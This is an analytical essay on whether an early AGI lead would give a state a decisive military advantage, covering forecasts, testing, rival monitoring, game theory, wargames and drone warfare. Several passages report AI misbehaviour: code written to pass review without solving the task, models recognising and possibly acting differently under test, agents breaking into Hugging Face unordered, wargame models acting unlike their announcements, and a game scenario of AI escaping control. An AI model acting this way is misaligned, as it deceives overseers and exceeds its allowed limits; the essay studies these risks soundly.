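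Some evidence since then has favoured the fast side. According to scaling01, the length of software task that AI models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. On 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer wrote that recent updates suggested advanced AI might arrive sooner than people had thought. They linked to the latest forecast from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, and to a November assessment by METR, a group that tests AI models, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published by the news site Defense One, reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

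Other findings from 2026 suggest that k was still low. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for an explosion, and Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its own research pace. If that was still true of the leading companies, a four-month lead was worth less than eight months of ordinary progress. Both findings describe 2026, so they can't rule out a sharp acceleration later. Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, also expressed scepticism in a September essay asking where the intelligence explosion was.

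The fullest case for slow change is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in 2025. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each stage has its own limits. In risky settings, developers often discover failures only through real-world use, which has to proceed cautiously. One of the essay's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did.

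The essay explicitly excludes military AI because much of it is secret and it has dynamics of its own. Armed forces might adopt AI faster than hospitals do, especially in wartime, when a government will accept more accidents. They might also be slower, for the reasons Horowitz gives. The essay still seriously challenges the idea that a better model quickly produces better forces, but it does not forecast how fast an army would adopt AGI.

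The two sides disagree most about whether automated AI research would run short of computing power for experiments or of real-world evidence. Aschenbrenner tried to answer the objection about computing power. Ho takes a middle position. In April 2026 he thought the gains from using AI in AI research were perhaps noticeable but not dramatic, and would probably matter more within a few years. Companies with more chips could then run more copies of the best AI, which might widen their lead even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

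Each side could also be right about a different stage. AI research could run ten times as fast while armies, factories and governments changed at their usual speed. The leading state would then have a remarkable AI but, for some time, much the same forces as before. This would weaken the claim that the first state to build AGI would win any war, even though the first two of the argument's four steps would be true.

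Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the prospect of an intelligence explosion supports both the belief that AGI is near and the belief that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Someone who stops expecting an explosion therefore has less reason to believe either. They add that losing the race would be much less frightening if AGI did not allow domination, because the losers might catch up in time.

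### Deploying AGI at scale

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI develops. That question is broader than which country builds AGI first, and deploying AGI at scale is a central part of it. One copy of an AGI could do the work of one very good analyst or engineer, but to change the balance of power, a state would have to run enormous numbers of copies and connect them to laboratories, factories and military units.

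The number of copies a state can run depends on its available chips and on how much computing each copy needs. A state with the best model could therefore run fewer copies than a rival whose model was slightly worse but needed much less computing. In AISI's tests, one attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 at advertised prices with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far than the others, and prices are only a rough guide to the computing power a model uses. Still, a rival could use cheap models for a great many routine jobs.

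The United States would have the advantage if the number of chips mattered most. scaling01 argues that in an all-out war, a country with a million of the latest chips could run more copies of an AGI, and run them faster, than a country with older hardware. An American lead of a few months in AGI would then come with a larger and possibly longer-lasting advantage in how much AGI the country could run.

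Deployment at scale also makes secrecy harder. A state could perhaps hide a few thousand copies of an AGI in a government laboratory, but it could hardly run millions across its economy and armed forces without many thousands of people seeing what the system could do. Each new user or contractor gives rivals another person to recruit or hack.

A follower can do considerable harm before it catches up. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. A state that deployed AGI throughout its economy would give a follower many more systems to attack.

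## Verification: testing one's own systems and monitoring a rival's

A state that planned to win a war with AGI would need to test its own system to know that it worked, and monitor its rival to know that the rival had nothing as good. Both are easy in chess, where every game is a test and anyone can look up an engine's results.

### Tasks with quick and certain results

Stockfish's developers can test a change in tens of thousands of games, each with an undisputed result. Miles Brundage, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI could far exceed people in any field that offers feedback, as AlphaGo did at Go. The technique is reinforcement learning, in which a system makes an attempt, gets a score and adjusts itself to score better. An AGI might need less feedback, but its owner would still want to see results before relying on it in a war.

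Finding software flaws is the military task most like chess. An attack on a copy of a program either works or fails, the attacker finds out at once, and trying again takes little effort. But the attacker needs a copy. Unlike the Firefox browser, which anyone can download, a rival's nuclear command software is secret and may run on unusual equipment. Even a cyber weapon may need physical trials. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the Stuxnet malware on centrifuges of the same type as Iran's.

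In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which a program from the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The program had trained on the equivalent of about 12 years of flying. But the simulator always gave it the exact position of the pilot's aircraft, and it made head-on gun attacks that Air Force training rules forbid as too dangerous. AI first flew a real jet in a mock dogfight against one flown by a human three years later, in September 2023. By then DARPA's teams had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of software, and the AI-flown jet still carried safety pilots.

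New weapons can fail badly if nobody tests them under realistic conditions. The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had hardly ever fired with a live warhead because torpedoes were expensive. It ran about ten feet too deep, its magnetic detonator often went off early or not at all, and its contact detonator tended to jam on a direct hit. Each fault hid the next, and the navy took until late 1943 to fix them all. Competent engineers could have found these faults with enough test shots. An AGI might have predicted some of them from the drawings, but the navy would still have needed to fire torpedoes to be sure.

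### Tasks that allow only one attempt

Deception gives much less feedback than air combat because it depends on what particular enemy commanders believe. In 1944 the Allies persuaded German commanders that the main landing in France would come near Calais, and Germany kept strong forces there for weeks after the landings in Normandy. The Allies could tell the trick was working because they were reading coded German messages. Without that, they would have found out only when the German army moved or stayed put. A trick that works once also warns the enemy, so past successes are a poor guide to the next attempt.

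Predictions of political collapse are even harder to test. In the summer of 2021 American officials expected the Afghan government to survive for months longer than it did. Half a year later they thought Kyiv might fall within days of a Russian invasion, but it held. They misjudged both governments despite having access to them. An AGI might read the available evidence better, but no one can rerun a war repeatedly to learn how often a government falls.

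A disarming strike is the extreme case. It can succeed against conventional forces if the attacker has rehearsed enough. Before the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli pilots practised for years, including on mock Egyptian airfields in the Negev desert. On the first morning they destroyed nearly 300 of Egypt's roughly 420 combat aircraft and won control of the air, but more than a quarter of the aircraft survived. If the same share of a rival's nuclear weapons survived a first strike, it would be a catastrophe for the attacker.

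Statistics show how much testing a state would need before it could trust such a strike. If a method fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than p, a tester needs that chance to be at most 5%, which requires roughly:

n = 3 / p

The table applies this to a rival with 200 warheads, assuming as before that one warhead's fate does not affect another's.

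| Chance of destroying each warhead | Chance of destroying all 200 | Trials needed, without a single failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 98% | 29,956 |

Stockfish's developers routinely play 30,000 games to test one change, but no state could stage 3,000 realistic attacks on a rival's submarines. A state could test the parts of an attack separately, and a good understanding of the physics would let it run fewer trials than the formula requires. However, separate tests miss faults that appear only when all the parts have to work together.

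### Whether the state can trust its own AI

An AGI would need testing too. Brundage writes that developers can build ever-smarter systems but do not yet know how to understand or control them reliably. In one of his examples, AI systems sometimes write code that they predict people will accept as a solution, even though it doesn't solve the problem. A commander would have trouble spotting the same flaw in a war plan, because the plan would look convincing and nobody could try it out before the war.

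Tests can also mislead if the AI behaves differently when it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably in a test. A system that can tell a simulated war from a real one might pass every exercise but act differently in the real one.

Competition leaves less time to look for such problems. Brundage found that AI companies in 2025 typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months. He attributes some of the change, but not all of it, to better testing methods. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written into their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did.

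In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face without any human order. If a state's AGI had a similar fault and did not reliably stay within its commanders' limits, then in a war it might attack a target the government had deliberately spared, such as a nuclear rival's early-warning radar.

A state with a system like this would gain less from being first, because every way of handling the problem has a drawback. If it tested for six months, a seven-month lead would shrink to one. If it had people approve every action, it would lose much of the speed that made the system valuable. If it used the system without either safeguard, it might start a fight it did not want. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that states that give up safety rules to win the race will end up deploying AGI they cannot control. He thinks this is a mistake because the lead they gain lasts only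 months. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would reply that those months could decide everything.

A state can still get a lot of use out of an AI it does not trust by giving it only work that people can check. Engineers can test a quieter propeller in a tank, whoever designed it, and a software attack on a copy of the target. This matters because most proponents expect AGI to produce military power mainly through research. Distrust would be a bigger problem for plans like James Lacey's, in which AI agents take over command.

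### Whether AI could speed up testing

Proponents can reply that AGI would speed up testing too. It could write better simulations, design more informative experiments, and run robotic laboratories day and night. With a good enough simulator, it might simulate thousands of wars in a few hours.

The best precedent for replacing physical tests with simulation is the American nuclear arsenal. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, yet its weapons laboratories certify every year that the arsenal works, using supercomputers and smaller experiments. They can do this because they have data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions to check their simulations against. A new kind of submarine detector would have no such record. Its designers would first have to collect measurements at sea, at different depths and in different seasons, and faster computers would not shorten the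 wait between seasons.

States have sometimes used a new weapon without a full test. The United States tested its plutonium bomb in July 1945 but dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having exploded one before, because its physicists were sure that the simpler design would work. An AGI that understood physics much better than people do might be able to predict just as reliably whether many other designs would work. This would help more with weapons whose success depends on physics than with those whose success depends on what the enemy does.

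In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, with AI helping to choose the recipes. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that it had made nothing new, partly because its software had misread the measurements. The robots had sped up the experiments, but people still had to check the results. Better AI should make fewer such mistakes, but a state in a hurry would still have to decide how many results to check, and every check takes time.

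### A race without a test explosion

On 3 September 1949, five days after the first Soviet nuclear test, an American aircraft over the Pacific collected radioactive dust that revealed the explosion. Building an AGI would leave no such trace. A company might train the model in a data centre that also serves ordinary customers, and its own engineers might disagree about whether the result was AGI.

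Governments have not settled what they would look for. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists held a forum at the US Capitol with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI. One of its subjects, according to the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), was which warning signs might show that more general and autonomous systems were emerging. The definition of AGI matters too. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which RAND asked participants to advise the US government after the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed that it gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

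Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks this uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself. Her chapter in the Kreps and colleagues collection starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another into doing the same. The dilemma gets worse when neither side can tell what the other has or how it plans to use it, because each then assumes the worst and may strike before it falls behind. She blames such uncertainty for the repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. AI is harder to observe than missiles because much of the progress is in data, code and private computers. Companies also do most of the work, and one of them could cause a crisis that no government intended.

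Kreps wants states to move through what she calls the "pre-AGI zone" quickly and fairly openly. She assumes that governments could see each other's test results and the scale of their training, though not their code. She also imagines AGI helping to prevent wars by showing leaders how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. Rival governments that used similar simulations might come to expect similar consequences. In her view, AGI should be shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon for whoever builds it first.

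The main weakness of Kreps's argument is that speed and openness may conflict. She admits that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. A government that believes the first state to build AGI will win any war has the strongest reason to hide its work. Brundage also thinks speed itself is dangerous, because it encourages companies and states to cut corners. Kreps wants a short period of uncertainty, but she expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

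History supports part of her case, because better monitoring has ended a false alarm before. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had convinced US intelligence that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

### What a state could see and what it could not

A state can watch the physical side of a rival's AI industry. Kreps mentions tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use. Satellites can photograph data centres under construction, along with their cooling equipment and power lines, and sales records show where some of the chips went. A data centre's power use gives a rough count of its chips. An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a 100-megawatt data centre could run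 around 70,000.

An estimate of a rival's computing capacity doesn't show how the rival has used it, since the same chips could be training a new model or answering customers' questions. The estimate also becomes a poorer guide to what the rival can build each year as algorithms improve. If their efficiency triples every year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a model that needed 90,000 chips would need only 10,000 two years later. A rival with a secret algorithmic improvement could build AGI in a data centre that foreign analysts had dismissed as too small.

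Satellites cannot see the things that matter most, such as code, training data, test results and the model itself. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec said in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China has models it has not released, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and said that it aimed to overtake the United States by 2030. That judgement about China's ambitions and general strength does not establish how good its best secret model is.

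Inspections could reveal more, but few states would allow them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, an inspector would need access to a country's commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies, which would make military AI recognisable through measures such as watermarks or separate hardware. This might help states agree on limits, but it would not show who was ahead, since a civilian AGI could also design weapons.

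### Whether monitoring would slow a race

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, uses game theory to ask why states would race towards a technology that they think might destroy them. The game has two identical states, meant to resemble the United States and China. Each can deploy AGI at a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the state that deploys second gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. Safety improves with the time τ spent on research, quickly at first and then more slowly, at a rate set by λ:

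π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

first state's expected payoff = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

second state's expected payoff = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The catastrophe would harm both states equally, whoever caused it, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. A state therefore prefers to go first whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S) × π), however severe the catastrophe would be. But it can expect to gain overall only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where each state rushes to deploy an AGI that it expects to leave it worse off.

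Suppose that the AGI is worth 40 units and has an 80% chance of being safe, that deploying it means a loss of 10 and a catastrophe a loss of 200, and that the second state gets nothing. The suicide region then runs from 12.5 to 62.5, which includes the prize of 40.

| What the state does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Deploys first, now | −18 |
| Waits, and its rival deploys now | −40 |
| Waits until its AGI is 98% likely to be safe, then deploys first | +25 |

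The last choice is the best, but only for a state that is sure its rival won't deploy in the meantime. Reliable monitoring could provide that assurance. Tan predicts that a leader who could see that its rival was years from AGI would stop rushing and spend the time on safety. This is the strongest argument for monitoring. Rough information would be enough, because the size of a rival's data centres might show that it was far behind.

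Tan expects monitoring to have the opposite effect near the end of the race. A state that sees its rival about to succeed might deploy an unsafe AGI first, in what he calls a "breakout". He argues this in words, but his payoffs imply when it would happen. Suppose the lagging state's AGI is 60% likely to be safe and its rival's is 80% likely. With a prize of 40, rushing would give the lagging state −66 and waiting −40, so it would wait. With a prize of 100, rushing would give it −30, so it would rush, accepting a 40% risk of catastrophe to avoid coming second. Something similar may have happened after the false alarm over missiles. In October 1961 an American official publicly described how far ahead the United States was, and some historians think this helped persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

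Tan assumes that the second state gets almost nothing, so the model is not evidence that the first state would win any war. It shows what states might do if they believed that it would. In the example with a prize of 40, the second state would prefer to wait if it expected to keep more than about 34% of the prize. A nuclear power that trusted its submarines might well expect to keep its independence and much else. Because the second state's choice depends on the share it expects, Tan wants states to combine monitoring with agreements to share the benefits of AGI.

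### What Washington would need to know

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a CNAS report, examines the national security risks of AI models that China releases. According to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), it proposes that the US Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major release. The summary puts Chinese models three to 12 months behind American ones. If the range is that wide for models that analysts can download and test, they will know much less about a model they have never seen.

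The other report, *Superpowers and AGI*, is about what Washington might do if China were about to build AGI first. Its author, Jacob Stokes, warns of a "surprise technological breakthrough", according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. His options range from espionage and cyber attacks to bombing data centres, which he calls the most dangerous. At an event in September 2026, he said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such measures, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. He compared this work to the early nuclear age, when policymakers had to learn the science before they could work out its consequences.

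Michael Kuiken, the US-China commissioner, had already told Axios in 2025 that the country should not count on its intelligence agencies to announce one day that China was further ahead than anyone thought. He took this as a reason for the United States to move faster. It is also a reason to be careful about acting on such an announcement, because warnings of a rare event are often false. Suppose there is a 5% chance that China is secretly close to AGI. Suppose too that American analysts would spot this 90% of the time, but would raise a false alarm 10% of the time when it was not true. If they raised the alarm, the chance that China really was close would be:

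(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

Even with good analysts, two out of three alarms would be false. The numbers are illustrative, but the United States has made this kind of mistake. In 2002 its intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles or active nuclear programme. Those weapons would have needed factories and materials that people could look for.

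Washington would also need to know where the AGI was. A finished model fits on a few hard drives, so destroying the data centre where a rival trained it might leave a copy somewhere else.

Searching for this information could alarm China. *Military strikes on China’s data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the report "highly inflammatory" and noted that one of CNAS's founders later became a White House official. It said some of the report's ideas might one day become policy. If the Chinese government agreed, it could interpret American surveillance of its data centres as preparation for an attack, and would then have good reason to hide or disperse them.

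## Wargames, and AI in the wars of the 2020s

No state has fought a war with AGI. The nearest evidence comes from simulated crises, exercises in which people play governments or military staffs, and recent wars in which armed forces used more limited AI, such as the systems that suggested targets and steered drones in Iran and Ukraine. Simulations and exercises show how models or people behave under particular rules, but nobody in them risks a real city. The wars show what limited AI does against a real enemy, but they don't show what AGI would do.

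### Three AI models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, reports 21 games in which AI models led two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

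Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave each option a number that the models could not see, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side whose option had the higher number gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game at once. At nuclear levels there was also a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would turn the chosen action into a more extreme one, and the other side could not tell that it was an accident.

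In nine games the models had up to 40 turns and no deadline. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The win and loss counts in the table exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline | Games in which it reached nuclear use or higher | Games in which it reached threats against cities or higher | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
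|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses | 79% | 29% | 7% |

When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, which made its announcements believable, but once a crisis became serious it usually went further than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, and it was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately.

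Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than that of the other models. It was restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents took advantage, but it often escalated sharply near the end of games that had one. In one game it announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini predicted another conventional move on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 chose several battlefield nuclear strikes, and an accident turned these into all-out war. GPT-5.2's other all-out war also began with an accident.

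Payne reports battlefield nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of a strategic strike in 76%. The first figure may be too high because he counts every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, which includes threats against cities. A game in which a state only threatened the other's cities would count as nuclear use. When one side took a nuclear action, including a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground.

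The rules help explain the last result. A side that made a concession would lose territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. A side that won with a nuclear attack also ended the game before the victim could retaliate on the next turn. Real deterrence depends on the victim being able to retaliate, so the games can't show whether a state with better AI could overcome a rival's second-strike capability.

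Some of the scenarios also encouraged escalation. One told the leaders that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, while whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks took place in that scenario. The leaders' position resembles that of a state that expects a rival's AGI to make its nuclear weapons useless, though human leaders might not react as the models did.

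### Whether the escalation came from the models

Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, got a different result from a similar game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, both played by AI. The players set their own goals and could make any move instead of choosing from a menu. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided war again when League and Dawson gave Red new battlefield nuclear weapons. The game led to nuclear attacks only when Red had an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms.

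Because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their setup differed from Payne's in more than one way, they can't tell whether his result came from the goals, the menu of moves or the models. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, varying the goals and the way players choose moves. Other experts blame the models' training data, which contain a lot of Cold War writing about threats and deterrence. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to cause harm, but that enough pressure could overcome that reluctance.

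Running one model through a thousand games would measure its habits precisely but would not show how they differ from a human leader's. Payne had no human players for comparison, though he cites a 2024 study in which AI models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. More games also would not stop a model from repeating history. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. A model that does this would be a poor guide to a new kind of war, but an AGI might not have the same weakness.

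### What the games suggest about better AI

In Payne's tournament, the newest model did not have the best record. Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly seven months older than GPT-5.2, a gap about equal to the average one that Epoch AI measured between the best American and Chinese models. Claude Sonnet 4 won eight of its 12 games against other models and GPT-5.2 won six, and each won three of the six games they played against each other. But a player no better than its opponents would win at least eight games out of 12 about 19% of the time. The rules also rewarded willingness to escalate, which is different from general ability. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that a seven-month lead is unimportant, but it gives no support to the claim that such a lead is decisive.

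Claude's forecasts were the most accurate of the three models', but its opponents could still surprise it. By turn 11 of one 12-turn game, it had almost four of the five points of territory it needed and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. A much more capable AI would probably make fewer mistakes like this, but its opponent could still do something it had never done before.

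GPT-5.2's behaviour in one kind of crisis was a poor guide to how it would act in another, which is a warning for any state that wants to rely on AI in a war. Someone who had tested it only in crises without a deadline would have thought it too cautious. All six of its wins came in games with deadlines, which would happen by luck only about 3% of the time if the two kinds of game were equally hard to win. Payne can't be sure that the deadlines caused the difference, because the scenarios with deadlines often had higher stakes too.

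In *Shall we play a game?*, a short summary of the study, Payne (2026) expects AI to advise human strategists and to help with combat decisions at lower levels of escalation. For those uses, how people respond to the AI matters as much as the advice it gives. Payne does not expect governments to let chatbots launch nuclear weapons.

### People planning with AI

Researchers at the US Army War College have watched officers plan with AI. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises from July 2025 involving Donovan, a system made by Scale AI. In a game about US Army operations in the Pacific, Donovan ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. One team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players noticed this only after 30 minutes of play. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The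 machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

In the other exercise, Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation. But neither the students nor the AI considered Taiwan, which the scenario had not mentioned, so the exercise leader had to point out the omission.

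Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot make the kind of inference that an unprecedented situation requires. Two exercises are not enough to establish that, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal. The students missed Taiwan too, so the exercise does not show that people are better at noticing what a scenario leaves out. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was also far behind the best models of late 2026. Earlier War College experiments found language models unreliable at calculation, geography and long-term memory, but newer models may have fewer of those problems.

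The planners' deference is more likely to remain a problem, because an AI's mistakes, like a chess engine's, become harder for people to recognise as it improves. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before they consult the AI and to see the AI fail in training before they rely on it, though both precautions take time.

Arquilla's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* describes a 2019 wargame at Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia, in which a small defending force soundly beat a much larger attacker. The defenders used AI to manage all their surveillance and reconnaissance, while the attackers relied on people. Defenders usually have an advantage, and one game can't show how much of the result was due to AI. Still, the result supports the claim that better information can make up for smaller numbers in a single battle.

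### An exercise about the race itself

Time followed 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers in Paris as they played another game, Intelligence Rising, in which teams race to AGI. The teams believed that reaching AGI first would bring enormous power. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which, according to the moderator, made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. By 2027 in the game, human-level AI was within reach, and neither team had spent any of its resources that turn on making AI safe.

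Eventually one team deployed a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe. The model improved itself and found software flaws that let it escape human control. It then killed everyone with a new form of nanotechnology, so the first team to deploy the most advanced AI lost along with the others.

The game's creators built into its rules their beliefs that extremely powerful AI will probably arrive within a few years and is highly likely to be dangerous. The ending is therefore weak evidence of what a real AGI would do. The players' choices are slightly better evidence of how people would behave. Informed people who thought that coming first would be decisive put speed ahead of safety, much as Tan's model predicts. But this was one session with 12 players, and the game's moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, hoped that they would leave with a stronger sense of urgency.

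### The air war on Iran

In the American and Israeli air war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines video, radar, intercepted signals and other data to help people find and choose targets. Even if James Lacey is right that Maven and Claude together made targeting fifty times as fast, targeting is only part of an attack. Crews still have to load weapons and fly to the target, and someone has to check the results.

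If targeting takes up a share s of the time needed for an attack, and AI makes it k times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If targeting takes half the time of an attack and becomes 50 times as fast, the whole attack becomes only about twice as fast. If targeting takes 90% of the time, the attack becomes about 8.5 times as fast. These shares are illustrative, but they show why greatly speeding up one step may speed up the campaign much less.

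Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, reports that the campaign hit an average of about 500 targets a day in its opening weeks. The Air Force's goal is 1,000 an hour, 48 times that rate. He calculates that 500 a day left just under three minutes per target, which he calls a terrible rush for the people who had to approve the strikes. This assumes that they considered one target at a time, whereas ten teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour for each. But the Air Force's goal would leave those ten teams 36 seconds per target, not much more than the 20 seconds that the Israeli officer using Lavender recalled spending.

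Speed did not prevent serious errors. On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and killed 150 people, including 120 children, by Arquilla's account. The school stood next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the targeting data was from before the school opened about a decade earlier. People approved the strike, but nobody checked recent satellite images. Military planners made similar mistakes before AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA used outdated maps to find another building. But faster targeting gives people less time to notice bad data.

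The bombing also failed to make Iran's government submit. Arquilla sees this as the latest of many such failures, since bombing an enemy's homeland has rarely won a war without other forces. If he is right, AI made the United States more efficient at a strategy that was unlikely to work. He believes AI is more useful for helping troops and ships fight, as drones do in Ukraine.

In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) draws almost the opposite lesson. He says the United States lost a war it should have won because it relied on expensive, outdated weapons and had too few drones. He argues that with tens of thousands of AI-guided drones a day, it could have destroyed most of Iran's military assets and perhaps kept the Strait of Hormuz open. Ferguson is a technology investor with stakes in Nvidia and many AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the importance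 of AI, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

The war cannot settle their disagreement, because nobody can rerun it with more drones or without AI. Without Maven, the campaign might have been slower or killed more civilians. More drones might have destroyed more of Iran's weapons and still left its government in power. But the outcome is a problem for the strong claim about AGI, because Iran did not give in even though it had no nuclear weapons and the United States had the world's leading AI industry and a far stronger air force. Proponents can fairly reply that AI only helped people choose targets, while an AGI could have helped design the weapons and plan the whole war.

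### Drones in Ukraine

The United States has the best AI models but does not make the most drones. Ferguson estimates that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, and its president expects the country to make ten million in 2026. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to increase production to 300,000 by 2027, which Ukraine would make in 15 to 30 days at Ferguson's estimated rate. Chinese manufacturers may make 8 to 15 million in 2026.

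Drones cause 70% to 80% of Russian casualties, according to Ferguson, and the front line has become a zone about 20 miles wide in which people often survive only minutes. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said that its drones hit nearly 180,000 Russian targets in May 2026, or about 5,800 a day. This is more than 11 times the average Arquilla gives for the opening weeks in Iran, though the figures are not directly comparable because a drone's target may be a single soldier. Even at that rate, Ukraine had not won the war by the summer. Many of Ferguson's figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in reporting success.

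Both armies keep adjusting to each other. Russia jams the radio links between drones and their operators, so Ukraine has given some drones AI that can finish an attack when the link fails. Because Ukraine has many more drones than trained operators, one person may guide several drones to the battlefield and choose their targets before AI takes over for the final approach. Russia now mass-produces drones as well. Ferguson says Ukrainian companies work directly with front-line units and bring out new versions within weeks.

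When weapons change this quickly, the enemy soon finds an answer to each new method. This seems to make a lasting advantage less likely for the first state to build AGI, but a lead of a few months in AI would span several of these cycles. If AGI could design and test each improvement much faster than a rival state could, the leader might always be one or two versions ahead, provided its factories could keep up.

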